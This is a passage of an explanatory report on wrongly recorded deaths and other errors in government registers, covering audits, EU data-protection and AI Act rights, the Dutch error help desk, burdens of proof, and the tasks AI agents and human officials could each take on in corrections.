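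In October 2026 the SSA announced that it had corrected nearly 50 million records as part of a fight against fraud, according to FOX 5 DC's *Social Security corrects nearly 50 million records in largest SSN cleanup* (2026). The changes included 17 million added dates of death, according to Money Talks News' *Social Security Database Gets Major Cleanup. Does It Impact You?* (2026). At the 2025 error rate, about 38,000 of those people would be alive, though the real number could be much lower if most of the 17 million died long ago. It isn't clear how much of the work was automated.

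### Locked out of the complaint

Suppose an agent wrongly records Maria Holm as dead on 3 March, and she finds out on 5 March when a shop declines her card. She can't log in to the register authority's website to complain, because the issuer of her electronic identification also receives death entries and has cancelled it. When she phones instead, the authority offers to send a code to the number in her online account, but it has closed that account. Her bank will reopen her bank account if she brings a certificate showing that she is alive, but the office that issues these certificates checks the same register, which lists her as dead.

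Every system in this example works as its designers intended. A dead woman's login is useful mainly to thieves, so cancelling it quickly is nearly always right. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often this locks out living people. The risk grows as authorities close counters and move complaints online, and an AI agent would make it worse if it answered questions only from people who had logged in. A program acting for the woman in this example wouldn't help either if its mandate ended when her death was recorded.

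One remedy is to restrict the login instead of cancelling it. For the first few months after a death entry, Maria Holm could still use her login to open one page, where she could object to the entry and ask for a call. A thief who had stolen her login could do little there except file a false complaint. The authority would also need to provide another way for people without a login to object, such as a phone number that a human answers, a service counter, or a form that a nurse or relative can send.

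A person trying to correct a wrong entry needs to reach someone with the authority to have it fixed. Bala Devi, an elderly woman in the Indian state of Haryana, submitted two affidavits stating that she was alive, but her pension didn't resume. The error was in the state's Family ID system. According to The Tribune's *Elderly woman attends redress camp to prove she is alive*, she then gave the same information in person at a complaints session led by a senior district official, who told officials to fix the error without delay. Her record was soon up to date.

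### Why a correction can fail again

The SSA normally requires a living person who has been recorded as dead to come to an interview and prove her identity. Staff must note when they met her, which documents she brought, where the false report came from and why it was wrong. They then update her payment record and remove the death from the agency's main file, which also removes it from the Death Master File. They give her a letter to show to banks, creditors, landlords' agents or clinics that still list her as dead.

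The auditors looked at how well staff followed these rules. They found 24,219 beneficiaries with at least one false death entry between January 2020 and December 2024, and examined a random sample of 175 whose entries staff had corrected:

| Result | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed the rules | 95 | 54 percent |
| Staff didn't document the reasons | 78 | 45 percent |
| Staff didn't update the payment record | 2 | 1 percent |

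In 61 of the 78 undocumented cases, the required record didn't exist. In the other 17, it lacked information such as whether the agency or someone else had made the mistake.

An undocumented correction can fail because the false report still exists in another system. Suppose a clerk changes Maria Holm's status back to "alive" on 20 March without documenting why. The hospital's system still lists her as dead, and the hospital sends its files again in April. The next clerk sees a new death report, finds no note explaining that the hospital confused two women, and records her death a second time. An agent assigned to reconcile the two databases would have even less reason to hesitate, since it might treat the April file as new evidence.

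A note such as "the hospital's report of 1 March concerns another woman" would prevent this. The register could then reject that report whenever it arrived again, but still accept a report of Maria Holm's actual death years later. The hospital should correct its own file too. If the notes show 300 false death reports from one hospital, the office can stop accepting that hospital's reports until somebody has found the fault. The SSA Office of the Inspector General points out that the agency can't trace the causes of such errors when staff don't record them.

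The staff may have left out the notes because of their instructions rather than carelessness. Experts told the auditors that the instructions clerks follow for people who turn out to be alive don't mention the separate procedure that requires the notes. An agent given only those instructions would presumably make the same omission every time. Ordinary software could block both clerks and agents from removing a death entry until someone has filled in the reason. The auditors made no formal recommendation, but suggested that the SSA clarify its instructions.

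If the sample is representative, about 10,800 of the 24,219 people have corrections without proper reasons. The estimate for payments is much less certain. Two people in the sample of 175 suggest about 280 in total, but the number could plausibly be from about 30 to 1,000. The audit covers only people whose death entries the agency had removed, and it doesn't report how long they had waited.

### Copies, arrears and damages

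A person who gets a correction letter from the SSA has to show it to every other organisation that holds the wrong entry. Some copies of the death file are easier to correct. The US Treasury's Do Not Pay service compares other bodies' payment lists with the file. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts 78 federal agencies and other bodies that could check the full file this way in March 2025. They receive the matches but not the file itself, so one correction at the Treasury prevents further false matches for that person at all 78. The Treasury has planned to update the data daily instead of weekly, which would shorten the wait for a correction by several days.

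There are good reasons to share death data. The Treasury estimates that access to the full file helped it prevent, find or recover $113.5 million in improper payments in 2024, at a cost of $4.6 million. But a daily update doesn't restart a payment that one of the 78 bodies has already stopped. Each body would have to record which decisions it based on a match and reopen them when the match disappears.

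Arrears don't always repair the harm. If Maria Holm gets 10 days of pension back, she has lost little money. Wells-Chapman's pension arrears would not pay her hospital bills, so her health insurer would have to treat her cover as if it had never stopped. Compensation for other losses is usually a separate claim. EU data protection law gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach, including distress, but they have to show the breach, the damage and the link between them. That is a lot of work for someone who lost £100 in late fees. HMRC compensated only 51 of the families in the British Child Benefit case. The Dutch state's scheme was much more generous, but it became a large bureaucracy.

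### European rights to a correction

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay". An authority must normally answer within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex. The regulation doesn't protect the data of the dead, but Maria Holm has these rights as long as she is alive, whatever the register shows.

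Article 18 can help someone facing a month without a pension. A person who disputes the accuracy of data can require an authority to restrict its use of the data while it checks them. The authority may then generally only store the data, although there are exceptions, including one for important public interests. If the pension office had restricted its use of Maria Holm's date of death on 5 March, it would have had no clear basis for stopping her pension on 10 March.

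Article 19 requires an authority that corrects data to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and to tell the person, if she asks, who the recipients are. The register authority would therefore have to notify the pension office, which would then have to notify the housing office. An authority that kept no log might argue that finding the recipients was too much work. That argument is weaker if an agent can read a log and send 40 notices in a minute.

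The EU's Court of Justice explained what "inaccurate" means in its *Deldits* judgment of 13 March 2025. The court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), describes the case of an Iranian who received refugee status in Hungary in 2014 because of his transgender identity. His medical certificates stated that he had been born female and that his gender identity was male. The asylum authority accepted this as grounds for protection but registered him as female. In 2022 it refused to correct the entry because he hadn't proved that he had undergone surgery.

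The court ruled that accuracy depends on the purpose for which an authority collects the data. If the asylum register exists to identify people, its gender entry appears to refer to the gender a person lives in. Hungary couldn't use its lack of a national procedure for recognising a change of gender as a reason to refuse the correction. The authority may reasonably require relevant and sufficient evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never proof of surgery.

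### A register that only copies

The purpose test leaves room for dispute, as a later Hungarian case shows. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, describes a transgender woman who asked for the entry on her sex to be corrected in the country's register of personal data and addresses. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, refused because this register copies the entry from the birth register, which records sex at birth, and the court considered the copy accurate. Szabó advised the woman's lawyer, and the rulings weren't public when he wrote, so his account gives one side's view.

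He argues that officials use the register to identify people in everyday life, and that the entry doesn't serve this purpose if it contradicts how the woman lives and looks. He suggests that the state could keep sex at birth in the birth register and her current gender in the register officials use to identify people. The Kúria replied in effect that courts can't add a new kind of entry without a law, and that registers lose their reliability if they contradict each other.

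The Kúria's concern for consistency is reasonable, but registrars could use its argument to excuse almost any error. If a register's purpose is to copy another register, any correctly copied entry counts as accurate. Registrars could tell Maria Holm that her date of death is correct because it matches the hospital's message. She could at least have the hospital correct its record, whereas national law gives the Hungarian woman no way to have the source corrected. Szabó wrote that the case would go to Hungary's Constitutional Court.

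An agent could easily make a similar mistake without relying on any legal theory. If someone asks whether an entry is right, the agent may compare it with its source, find no difference and reply that the entry is correct. It should instead say that the entry matches its source, name the source and explain how to challenge it.

### The right to an explanation

People can't challenge a decision if they don't know what it was based on. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, in terms that let her understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her the algorithm is not enough. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit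 assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what she may see.

The customer also had reason to doubt what the firm had told her. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that if a firm disclosed one result but used another, it has to explain the one it used. An agent's own account of its reasons may be wrong, so its explanations should come from the log of what it retrieved and which rule the software applied. The model should do no more than put that record into plain words.

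A letter stating that Maria Holm "no longer meets the conditions" for a pension does little to help her. A useful letter would say that the office stopped her pension because the register shows that she died on 1 March, that the entry is based on a hospital's message, that she would still be getting the money without that entry, and whom to call. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites the legal scholars Edwards and Veale for the point that an explanation can be accurate and still not help a person contest the decision, correct the data or object.

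The ruling concerned automated decisions covered by Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further in one respect by also covering decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The system must be for a high-risk use listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a fixed rule stopped Maria Holm's pension, she would have to rely on data protection law instead, since the act doesn't cover such rules.

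Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to December 2027, but not Article 86. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date didn't change. In practice the right may be weaker than the date suggests. The rules that define which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so an authority could argue that no system has that status yet. It could also cite the transitional rule for systems already in use. A court will probably have to decide whether either argument works.

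### The Dutch help desk

Since 1 January 2021, the Netherlands has had a help desk for errors in government registers, the Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties (MFO). It is part of RvIG, the agency that manages the Dutch population register. According to *Reporting center for errors in government registrations*, a page by the Dutch municipality of West Maas en Waal, people should first contact the organisation that holds the wrong data, but the help desk steps in when, for example, they can't tell which organisation that is.

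According to the trade magazine Computable, the help desk's staff work with everyone involved until the data are right, and meanwhile try to stop any reminders and fines caused by the error. They also help when the data are correct but an office has misread them. Few complaint offices deal with the consequences of an error as well as the entry itself.

The Dutch help desk for errors in government registers received 29 reports in its first month, according to *Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties* (2021) by VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. The yearly number rose from 504 in 2021 to 1,115 in 2023, according to the research firm Panteia's evaluation of the help desk for the interior ministry (BZK). BZK gives the same figure for 2023, along with 7,115 reports to RvIG's separate help desk for identity fraud. No later annual count of reported errors seems to be public.

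Panteia's *Evaluatie Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties* evaluates the Dutch help desk for errors in government registers, using surveys of 1,000 firms and more than 750 citizens and 23 interviews. People who had used the help desk mostly found its staff expert, reliable and helpful. It had enough staff for the roughly 20 reports it handled each week, but few people knew that it existed, and it would probably have too few staff if it became better known. In the Netherlands, 2.6 percent of address registrations are wrong, which would be more than 400,000 people. Most of them can go to their municipality, but reports from even a small share of the others would overwhelm the help desk.

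Panteia also found that the help desk's staff couldn't look anything up in the population register and had no formal authority to make recommendations to the organisations that keep the data. Some errors that people had hoped the help desk would fix therefore remained.

A proposed law addresses the first weakness. According to a government memo on Internetconsultatie.nl, the help desk depends on whatever data people send it, which can make it hard to find where an error arose and how it spread. The bill would let staff request data from other registers and use the citizen service number. The draft on Internetconsultatie.nl would also allow a report "by or on behalf of" the person affected, which might include one prepared by that person's AI agent. In its *Jaarplan 2025* (2024), RvIG expected the public consultation to begin around the end of 2024, but it is unclear whether the bill has become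 law.

The same agency is also trying to find errors before people have to report them. In February 2026, RvIG (2026) announced new software that compares the population register with the courts' custody register and the national register of addresses. The software also looks for contradictions between relatives' records, such as a marriage that appears in only one spouse's record. It appears to use fixed rules rather than an AI agent, and it can't detect a false record of death that has been copied into every register.

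### Who should have to prove the error

Most registers presume that an entry is correct, so anyone who disputes it has to prove it wrong. This is reasonable when that person has the best evidence. A man who wants to change his date of birth can ask the country where he was born for a certificate, which the Dutch or Swedish authority often can't do. He may also gain from a change, for instance by drawing a pension two years earlier.

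A false record of death needs a different rule. Maria Holm can show that she is alive, but she can't explain why the register lists her as dead, because the authority holds the hospital's message. Once she has appeared with a photo identity document, the authority should have to produce the evidence for her death or remove the entry. This would give the authority a reason to document its entries properly, which it lacks under the usual presumption because its poor records hurt only her.

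The main objection to easy corrections is that they invite fraud. A son could bring an impostor to the office to keep drawing his dead mother's pension, and a criminal could take over a dead person's identity. Similar fraud occurs in the Haryana database that listed Bala Devi as dead. The Tribune reports that some families had themselves falsely recorded as poor to get benefits, and that police in one district had arrested seven people. Officials there therefore have some reason to distrust affidavits.

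How much proof an authority should demand depends on how many honest people will be unable to provide it. Suppose 1,000 people a year tell an authority they are alive, and 20 of them are lying. A strict rule requiring several original documents stops 18 of the liars but also turns away 100 honest people who can't find the papers. A milder rule requiring an interview and one document stops 15 of the liars and turns away only 10 honest people. The milder rule therefore helps 90 more honest people but lets through three more liars.

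Fraudsters would notice the milder rule. If it attracted 100 of them instead of 20, 25 would get through instead of 2, which still seems acceptable in exchange for helping 90 people who have lost their income. If it attracted 500, 125 would get through, and the strict rule might be better. These figures are invented, but an authority could measure the real ones by investigating random samples of the corrections it has accepted and refused. Most authorities probably know more about the corrections they accepted, because there is no case to study when a person gives up.

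The rule should also differ between entries. A mistaken change of address is easy to reverse, so a lease and a plausible account should usually be enough. Removing a parent takes something away from another person, who must have a chance to object, and it often requires a court. *Deldits* suggests that, for any entry, an authority may ask for relevant evidence but not for evidence the person can't reasonably be expected to produce.

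### What an agent could do

Much of the work of correcting an entry is tedious, and an agent could do it well:

| Step | What an agent could do | What needs a human official |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching someone | Take a complaint at any hour and in any language | Call back someone who can't log in |
| Proving the error | Find the evidence behind the entry and list what is missing | Meet the person and settle conflicting evidence |
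| Changing the entry | Draft the correction with its reason and both sets of dates | Approve it, or refuse it and answer for that |
| Correcting copies | Notify every recipient and chase those that don't confirm | Deal with an office that refuses |
| Restoring payments | Calculate the arrears | Order an advance before the file is complete |
| Compensation | Collect receipts and prepare the claim | Decide what the harm was worth |

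An agent could help most by finding the copies. It could go through the register's log, see that Maria Holm's nephew ordered an extract on 6 March, and tell her that an insurer may have it. It could also repeatedly ask each office whether it has restarted her payments, which a clerk with a backlog seldom has time to do. The agent must not reveal her data to anyone who merely claims to be her, so until she has proved her identity, it should accept information but not give any out.

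An agent could also become another obstacle if it can only repeat what the register shows. It would then tell Maria Holm that she is dead. As soon as someone disputes their recorded death, identity or nationality, the agent should hand the case to an official and give the person a case number and the official's name. That official needs the power to change the entry and restart payments the same day, or at least to order others to do so. The Dutch help desk shows that competent staff can do a lot without these powers, but still get stuck at some points.

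Finland already requires a human to decide when someone demands the correction of an automated decision. Requiring the same for death entries would not be expensive. If each of the 12,504 false death entries in the United States took an official two hours, the work would occupy about 15 full-time staff. They would also have to see people who turned out to be lying, and visit those who, like Wells-Chapman, were in hospital when they learned they had been recorded as dead.
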